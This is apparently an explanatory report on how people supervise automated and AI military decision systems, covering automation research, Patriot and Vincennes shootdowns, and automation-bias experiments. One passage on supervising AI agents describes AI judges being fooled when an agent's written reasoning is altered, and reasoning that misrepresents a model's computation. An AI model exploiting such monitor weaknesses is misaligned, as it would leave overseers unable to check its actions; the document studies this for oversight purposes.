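"More automation" could mean that a machine gathers more information, or that it decides what to do. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a scheme that separates these. They divided a task into four stages, and a machine can perform each stage to a different degree. For the suspected launcher, the stages might look like this:

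| Stage | Less automated | More automated |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Software records the video and an analyst searches it | Software searches the video and shows only clips with vehicles |
| Analyse information | Software puts radar and signals on one map | Software concludes that the vehicle is a launcher |
| Select an action | Software lists the aircraft in range | Software recommends one aircraft and a time to strike |
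| Carry out the action | An officer sends the order | Software sends the order unless an officer stops it |

The degree of automation is higher if the machine does more within a stage or also takes on a later stage. It is a ranking without units, so nobody can say one system has twice as much automation as another. Some pairs can't even be ranked, such as a system that analyses everything but recommends nothing and one that does only a little analysis and then recommends a strike.

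### What 18 experiments found

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues, including Wickens, published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the systems within each experiment and calculated how closely each outcome followed the ranking. The correlation they used, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to +1 and is positive if an outcome rises with the degree of automation. They then averaged across experiments:

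| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine performance but made people worse at the task when they had to resume it by hand. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* explains that this is called the lumberjack effect because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

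The evidence that automation worsens performance after a failure is weaker than the evidence that it improves routine performance. Nine experiments measured performance after a failure. It got worse with more automation in five, showed no relationship in two and improved in two, although one of those improvements was close to zero. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. In a two-tailed test, the losses in performance after failure (p = 0.031) and in situation awareness (p = 0.049) would both miss the usual 5 percent threshold, while the gain in routine performance would pass easily. The fall in workload was not statistically significant even in a one-tailed test.

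Onnasch and colleagues found that the losses seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. One explanation is that a recommendation lets people skip thinking through the situation, which they would have to do if they chose for themselves. By this account, Maven is safer when it combines radar and video on a map than when it ranks the weapons. The greater risk would also apply to the Agent Network, because it is designed to bring commanders options.

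*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared manual operation, full automation and partial automation, in which a computer located and identified the target but the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This supports leaving the final action to a person on performance grounds, apart from any legal or moral reason. But pilots who respond quickly may still fail to notice that the computer has identified the wrong target.

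The meta-analysis has the same limitation because it measured failure as a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the whole task themselves. An AI system that mistakes a water tanker for a launcher keeps running and shows its usual yellow box, so nobody receives a signal to take over. Bainbridge argued for this reason that automatic systems should fail obviously. People probably do even worse with errors they have to discover themselves, but that needs separate evidence.

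### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

Most of the dispute over the lumberjack effect is about whether it occurs outside simple experiments. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested it with expert operators performing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a complete control room. It did not find the trade-off.

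There are good reasons why professionals might escape it. They know the plant, have procedures for faults, and work in a room full of other information, so one automated function matters less to their overall understanding. In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. If so, researchers should study real work and derive principles from it instead of scaling up laboratory results.

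In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the simulator study couldn't support such a strong conclusion. They objected that it didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test both halves of the trade-off. They also criticised how it assessed situation awareness and suggested that it might have been too small to detect an effect. They argued that the operators' own ratings gave the lumberjack effect some support.

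If a study could easily have missed an effect, its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. But the meta-analysis doesn't establish the effect firmly enough to justify ignoring a null result from a realistic study. It is reasonable to expect some loss after failures, with the size depending heavily on the people and the job.

A military headquarters is closer to a nuclear control room than to a laboratory route-choice task in its complexity, teamwork and professional staff. However, nuclear operators train regularly for faults in a plant whose design changes slowly. Many Maven users never trained as targeting specialists, and most staff in the US Army's command-post exercises had taught themselves to use their workstations. In their preparation, they may be more like laboratory participants, who have to cope with a system's failure soon after first using it.

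### What AI agents add

Taking over from older automation usually meant doing the same task by hand. That may not be possible with agents. If 20 people with Maven do the work of 2,000, they can't do all of it by hand when the software fails. They can do less, ask another headquarters for help, or continue with software they no longer trust. An agent network that searches far more intelligence than any staff could read would widen the gap between what the software does and what people could do by hand.

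*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews research on how much systems should reveal to their users. It suggests that the automation conundrum may get worse with agents that work independently but still need supervision. Richard and colleagues' August 2026 review of how militaries test such agents explains in more detail what makes supervision harder.

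**The operator's understanding can go out of date.** Supervisors rely on a mental model of what a system is doing, what it will do next and where it stops being reliable. Nobody can fully inspect how an agent reasons, so users have to build this model from experience, and it can go out of date as the agent's memory grows. Richard and colleagues note that the agent's interpretations can persist into later plans even after attempts to correct them. An officer who corrects a misidentified bridge on Monday may not expect the same mistake in Thursday's supply plan. Training before deployment helps, but it isn't enough if the agent's behaviour has since changed. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES, 2025) adds that organisations often expect people to make up for AI's weaknesses, even though hidden limits in the AI's training make this very difficult.

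**There is less time to intervene.** When agents delegate parts of a task to other agents, work moves faster and mistakes take effect sooner. Suppose one agent puts an enemy unit on the wrong side of a river, a second plans a supply route to match, and a third recommends a strike. By the time an officer sees the result, three outputs agree, and the error may look better supported than when there was only one. Richard and colleagues warn that an error can gain authority from each agent that passes it on, although in some arrangements it fades instead. They also report that, in studies of people supervising remote or multiple systems, the time available is one of the strongest predictors of whether a takeover succeeds, and often matters more than experience. If that holds in a headquarters, better training can only partly compensate for a faster system.

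**There is more to watch.** A supervisor of several agents has to follow what each one is doing and what they pass to each other. Fan-out estimates are of limited help because a drone that needs attention usually stops or drifts off course, while an agent with a false assumption may keep producing well-written plans. Reading the agent's reasoning may not help either. Conklin and colleagues point out that AI systems can produce written reasoning faster than an operator can read it, and that it often doesn't accurately reflect the computation that produced the answer.

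Other AI systems could check the agents, and they can read faster than an officer. But someone would still have to notice when the checking system fails, which is the question Bainbridge raised about alarms. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no AI judge performed well on every type of task. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. An enemy able to influence what an agent writes could exploit this weakness. Richard and colleagues conclude that AI judges are better suited to exploring behaviour and sorting cases than to certifying a system.

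### When approval becomes a rubber stamp

Richard and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with a hypothetical system that keeps reassigning tasks as the condition of military units changes. Officers have the least time to intervene when operations are moving fastest. As the system improves, they approve more of its recommendations because more are right, though habit may also play a part. If they approve nearly everything, the system is in effect making the decisions.

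A headquarters can't tell from the approval rate alone whether officers approve most recommendations because the system is usually right or because they aren't checking. If the system is right 99 percent of the time, an officer who checks every case carefully will approve 99 percent of its recommendations, and so will an officer who checks nothing and rejects one in a hundred at random. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject recommendations and why. That would help, but a headquarters would also need to find out which of the approved recommendations were wrong, which is often impossible in war.

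Richard and colleagues identify supervisability as a problem but do not assess it. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and worked out what testers would have to establish to determine whether an agent's behaviour can be specified, stays stable and remains sound when agents work together. They left supervision for future research because it depends on both the operator and the system, and measuring it requires experiments with people. The stability problem also has to be solved first, because an officer can't learn how far to trust an agent whose error rate keeps changing.

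Their warnings about supervising agents therefore combine older research on automation with the known properties of agents. The closest recent studies they cite, both from 2026, observed people using software and web agents. Users couldn't fully inspect what a fast, complex agent was doing, so they tried to anticipate trouble, relied on rules of thumb and checked selected steps. That may be a sensible use of limited attention when a mistake means a broken web page that someone can repair. An officer who checks selectively needs a way to know which steps are dangerous, and is least likely to check the agent's most convincing errors.

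## What happened when air defence crews supervised automated weapons?

Air defence crews have dealt with convincing machine errors for decades. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as missiles, killing three airmen. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, although its computers had tracked the plane correctly. Official inquiries reconstructed all three cases, which makes them some of the best evidence on how people supervise automated weapons in combat. But these inquiries cover only failures, and nobody seems to have counted how often a crew stopped a mistaken shot.

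### Two ways to run a Patriot battery

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a van where soldiers watch tracks, the objects the radar is following. Software classifies each track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode but only on the loop in automatic mode, when the battery fires unless someone stops it.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who also co-wrote the study of networked command posts, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a mistaken shot would have mattered little compared with a missed warhead. Patriot works lower down, where friendly jets and airliners also fly. Early studies found Patriot's rules too "brittle" for ambiguous cases. When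 the Army fielded the system in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode against any target.

The Army changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. A ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to approve each step of an interception. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot hit, but the Army came out of the war confident in the system.

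### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Tornado jet returning from Iraq began its descent towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. No answer came, and the crew fired in self-defence.

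The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) identifies several causes. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

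According to the British board of inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at under ten seconds, without explaining the difference. The board's figure is probably more reliable, because the board had the flight recorder and the witness statements. The crew might have had time to call the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

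In the British account, the crew launched the missile, so the machine did not act alone. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Having people make the decision made little difference because the crew's training and rules led them to accept the classification.

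### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. A launcher on standby cannot fire, so commanders could check again before any engagement. This also made the launcher setting the only thing preventing a shot once the software had classified a track as a ballistic missile.

On 2 April, a battery near Karbala in central Iraq reported an incoming missile to its command centre. The object was an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. A second battery, closer to the front, then also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

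The reports may not have been independent. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Drawing on investigations of the incident, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding adds in *Machine Failing* (2024) that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". If so, a second battery nearby was more likely to show the same false track than to reveal the error.

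The tactical director, who oversaw the batteries from battalion headquarters, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the order would only have readied the launchers. In automatic mode, it removed the last obstacle to firing, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found the F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it.

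Accounts of the order differ. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision to fire. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial rewrite of a news report, quotes the official summary, according to which the centre broke procedure by ordering the battery "to launch status". This account is closer to Hawley's version, but the source is weak.

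Hawley also says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

### How often was Patriot wrong?

Two of 11 Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were mistakes. The other nine were against real ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. It counted eight of those as successful and the ninth as probably successful. A Central Command spokesperson also gave the figure of nine in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* mislabels all 11 as "ballistic missile engagements", though he had counted them correctly in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011).

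Ding's figure is 25 percent, or three of 12, because he counts an incident in which an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his aircraft. That was a dangerous misidentification, but the battery did not fire.

The same two mistakes look very different as a share of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one for every 20,500. If *e* is the chance that a sortie ends this way, the share of engagements that hit a friend is:

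41,000*e* / (41,000*e* + 9)

With *e* at 1 in 20,500, the result is 2/11. Even if engineers had halved the error rate, one engagement in ten would have hit a friendly aircraft, because there were thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile. This is a rough calculation, since some aircraft passed several batteries and others passed none. So even if a crew correctly believed that the software almost never misclassified an aircraft, they could be wrong to treat a missile alert as near-certain.

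### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question did not surprise Hawley, who had written a paper in 1992 warning the Army about relying on automatic mode, to no effect. A technical specialist from the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. But Hawley says researchers can foresee only the kinds of error people will make with a system, not when or how often.

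He blames several failures that reinforced one another. After 1991 the Army taught crews to trust Patriot without question, although tests had shown that its software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and trainers did not tell crews about it. The Army also cut training and put less experienced people in the van. Crews trained on fixed drills, which made them quick at routine engagements but gave them little practice in questioning a classification. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

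The design also gave operators few "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for ways to influence an engagement. They could leave automatic mode on or turn it off, but had little control over the steps in between. This helps explain why units improvised with the launcher settings after losing confidence in the software.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. This fits the Tornado shootdown, where the crew had to decide whether to fire but had learned to decide only one way. It fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well, because the crews had stopped the system from firing and then accidentally allowed it to fire. Hawley also doubts that training can fully solve the problem, since even good operators struggle to stay vigilant and can lose track of what the system is doing.

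### What the Army changed, and the case for automatic mode

The most drastic change came during the war. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

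The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as the standby trick, but nobody has to change the state of the launchers. The Army also added checks by higher headquarters, and trainers now use incidents like those in Iraq to teach crews how to question a classification. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepted the system could be wrong.

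Hawley wrote in 2017, however, that the Army had not substantially lengthened training or kept people in the job long enough to become experts. During a 2006 test of new software, mistaken shots at friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley had recommended many of the missing reforms, so he is not a neutral judge, but the Pentagon's director of operational testing also found that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The Army may have done more since 2017.

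Hawley nevertheless accepts that some attacks require a high degree of automation. In a saturation attack, an enemy fires so many missiles at once that operators could be overwhelmed if they had to approve each shot or interfered too often. If 20 missiles arrived over two minutes, one operator would have six seconds for each. The Defense Science Board similarly thought that Patriot's largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to Iraq, where there were few missiles and many aircraft. The right mode therefore depends on what is in the air, and somebody has to notice when that changes.

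### The Vincennes: right data, wrong report

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and helps the crew engage them. Early in the flight, an operator picked up an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and labelled the airliner an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the equipment pointed at the airfield.

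Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but in about the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that it was descending towards the ship. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the crew member's console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking his own console. The captain was occupied with the gunboats and had less than a minute to make the final decision. The plane had not answered the ship's warnings, and he fired when it was about nine miles away.

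The investigators consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfilment". Once the crew member was sure he was seeing an attack, his mind may have rejected data that didn't fit. The mistake was harder to catch because the large screens the commanders shared could not show altitude in real time.

The reviewing officers disagreed about whether the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that a correct report would have changed the captain's mind, given the other signs of an attack. Ding describes another possible cause of the mistaken report. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who looked up the old number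 would then have seen an aircraft that really was descending.

The Patriot crews believed software that was wrong. If the investigation is right, the Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake and did not use correct information that Aegis showed them. Telling crews to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped Flight 655. The Vincennes crew needed a quick way to check one decisive fact, and a colleague willing to check it.

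That kind of challenge was apparently also missing in December 2024, when another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the Navy blamed poor joint training, a lack of cohesion in the carrier strike group and too little "forceful backup" on the ship. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

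### Were the operators or the developers at fault?

Stress, vigilance and trust explain what the crews did in the final minutes, but Ding argues that the more important mistakes came years earlier, in how the military bought and developed the software. Under the "waterfall" method, developers finalise the requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. The people who will use it have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing displays, hidden flaws that users would have found, and known flaws that nobody fixes.

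The Vincennes case supports his argument about displays. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, pushed for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so crews had to work this out by comparing altitude readings. Jaffe also recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours.

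The Patriot case supports Ding's point about known flaws. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the poor performance of identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, already seen in training exercises, had never led to a robust fix. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), earlier tests had overloaded aircraft transponders with identification requests. But Ding puts too much of the blame on Patriot's developers, since the transponder that failed was part of the British Tornado.

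One way to test the two explanations is to ask what could have prevented each shot:

| Aircraft | What the crew could have done | What designers could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Wait for the flight path to change | Narrow the missile criteria; warn the pilot of a transponder failure |
| F/A-18 | Check the mode before readying the launchers | Require separate consent to fire; filter out false tracks |
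| Flight 655 | Read the altitude on a console | Show altitude and rate of climb on the shared screens |

Both columns contain plausible remedies for every case, so the explanations are compatible. Hawley himself traces the crews' errors to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders made years before. Ding doubts that more experienced Patriot operators could have reduced the risk much, because the crews had so little time and information. In the Tornado case, however, the British inquiry found that a short delay would probably have been enough.

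Ding's theory also doesn't easily explain why these systems failed when others did not, because the waterfall method was standard for military software. He contrasts them with a flight-planning tool that the Air Force developed with constant user feedback and repaired within hours during the 2021 Kabul evacuation. He acknowledges that this was one mission and that the consequences of an error were different. He also accepts that the ghost tracks would have been hard to find during development.

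One practical advantage of design changes is that they work on every watch, even when the crew is tired or inexperienced. But they rarely remove the need for training. Hawley's team found that each change to Patriot's controls gave operators something new to learn.

### What carries over to AI decision support

AI agents that share a faulty input can falsely corroborate each other in the same way. Rare targets also remain a problem. If software scans a city where almost every vehicle is civilian, even a tiny error rate per vehicle can make a large share of its alerts wrong.

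The problem with the launcher order could recur with agents that carry out tasks in a chain. A staff officer might approve what looks like a preparatory step without knowing that another agent is set to act as soon as that step is complete. Decision support that only makes recommendations does not have this problem.

Officers reviewing targets at a headquarters often face less time pressure than air defence crews. The Patriot and Vincennes crews believed that something was about to hit them, so waiting seemed as dangerous as firing. An officer reviewing a building or a parked vehicle can often wait and ask for another source, which should make human review more effective than it was in the Patriot van. A headquarters loses that advantage if it uses the extra time to process more targets.

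Errors may also be harder to correct in AI systems than they were in Patriot. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were explicit, so the British board could read them and recommend tighter ones. A model trained on data has no such explicit criteria, and retraining it to fix one mistake can introduce others. The Army also learned of its mistakes quickly because friendly aircraft were missing, but a headquarters that strikes the wrong vehicles could keep using the same faulty classification for months.

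## Do people rely on AI advice too much or too little?

The Patriot crews in Iraq accepted an incorrect classification, while the crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct data on their own consoles. Psychologists call relying too much on a machine "automation bias" and rejecting its advice when it is right "algorithm aversion". Experiments have produced both. The few that tested military personnel found less over-reliance than critics of AI targeting tend to expect. But these experiments mostly used short tasks, and people may behave differently after weeks with a system that is nearly always right.

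### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. For example, an analyst might overlook a second launcher because the software drew no box around it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice even though other information contradicts it. The analyst might nominate a water tanker as a target because the software had labeled it a launcher.

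*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

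There were 100 events over eight flights. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. On average, the two groups scored as follows (some figures come from subtracting the reported averages):

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
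| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid overlooked 41 percent of the events that the aid missed, while students without it overlooked 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Even so, the aid was worth having, because it prevented about 11 errors per student and caused about six. The abstract of the 1999 article emphasises that people without the aid did better, but this was true only when the aid failed.

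Overconfidence in the aid doesn't seem to explain these errors. On average, the students thought its instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors. An officer can therefore believe that a system is unreliable and still stop looking for what it misses.

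### When is rejecting advice a mistake?

In the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts by either an algorithm or a person. People who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They were more forgiving when a person made the same mistake.

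Whether someone relies on a machine too much or too little depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose an officer is right about 80 percent of vehicles (*p*) and the software about 95 percent (*q*). Half the vehicles are launchers, and the two make their errors independently. When they disagree, the chance that the software is right is:

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

The result is 0.19/0.23, or 83 percent, so an officer who wants to be right as often as possible should usually defer to the software. But if the software is right only half the time, the same formula gives 20 percent, and the officer should usually ignore it.

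Whether an officer should follow AI advice also depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. If striking a civilian vehicle is nine times as bad as letting a launcher escape, an officer should strike only when at least 90 percent sure that the target is a launcher. Below that threshold, holding fire is sound even if the software is probably right. A low approval rate for AI recommendations therefore isn't enough to show algorithm aversion.

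### Why better advice can hide its remaining errors

An officer who spends three minutes on each check of software that is right 90 percent of the time will find an error about every half hour. If the software is right 99.5 percent of the time, the officer will find one about every ten hours. Such long gaps help explain the automation conundrum, in which supervisors become less alert as a system becomes more reliable.

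The errors that remain may also be more convincing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that AI often fails by producing plausible but false output rather than by breaking down obviously. It also cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

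Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. But the less accurate systems in the comparison were also less consistent, which could explain the result instead. Occasional periods of frequent errors may remind people to check in a way that a steady, moderate error rate would not.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Most early experiments on automation bias used small American samples and had nothing to do with war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a 2022 survey to test 9,000 adults on a military task, with about 1,000 people in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city-dwellers.

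Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they had ten real rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. In the first five rounds, the aircraft's features were partly obscured. The last five were harder, and one feature could be completely hidden.

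After giving an answer, participants usually received advice and could change their minds. The researchers varied three things at random:

- **Source:** the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- **Testing:** the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing and training.
- **Accuracy:** the advice was right or wrong.

These combinations make eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and couldn't change their answer.

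People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They did so most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for an AI than for a person. The description of the adviser's testing raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points.

Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how people's background in AI affected their reliance on it, and they combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the lowest scores, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. By this account, complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust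 it too much, and experts are better calibrated.

The curve is plausible, but switching isn't the same as automation bias, because some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one. More direct support comes from participants who had done badly in practice, whose accurate use of AI advice rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. Few people were at the top of the scale, too. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 out of 1, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

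People who were better at the task switched their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Under the formula, less skilled people should switch more often, since people who are often wrong have more to gain from advice.

### How West Point cadets compared with civilians

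In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited all 529 students in a required international relations course, and 236 completed the task for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Officers under pressure to act quickly might rely on AI more than civilians do, but West Point teaches cadets about AI and about making decisions with serious consequences, which might lead them to rely on it less. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more enthusiastic about its benefits, but they were also more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

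Kahn and colleagues analysed only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants in the harder ones sometimes couldn't check the advice for themselves:

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

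The adjusted rates are higher because they count only trials in which the AI's advice was wrong. That was about half of them, so the rates roughly double, to 20 out of about 258 for cadets and 143 out of about 796 for civilians. The adjusted rates also account for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' background and trust in AI. With or without these adjustments, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

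Cadets also seem to have been more selective. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a person. That description made almost no difference to the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues describe the 45 percent figure as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but this conclusion looks doubtful. They say they selected trials in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's first answer, yet the number of trials is about what one would expect if they had included all the easier rounds with AI advice. For the cadets, 236 people playing five rounds each, with four of the nine conditions included, would give about 524 trials, close to the 516 in the analysis.

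If so, the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, and they kept their first answer in 229 of them. The cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of these trials the AI was probably agreeing with them, and keeping their answer did not mean rejecting its advice. The civilians had identified only 52 percent correctly in practice, little better than chance, so they presumably had more mistakes to correct. The similar totals could therefore hide a difference in how often the two groups refused a correction.

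Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that even when the AI disagreed, people may have kept their answer because they felt sure of it, not because they distrusted the AI. They also count the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, although the official investigation suggests that the crew misread data rather than knowingly rejecting a recommendation.

The finding about wrong advice is stronger, but it also has limits. The participants were cadets rather than commanders, and they spent a median of 12 minutes on a task with no lives at stake. The two surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT wasn't released until November 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the task, but such knowledge may still affect how people respond to AI advice. The experiment also couldn't measure omission errors, because participants could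 correct an answer only if they received advice.

### Experiments with Israeli and Australian personnel

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI decision support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

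The essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his co-authors found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

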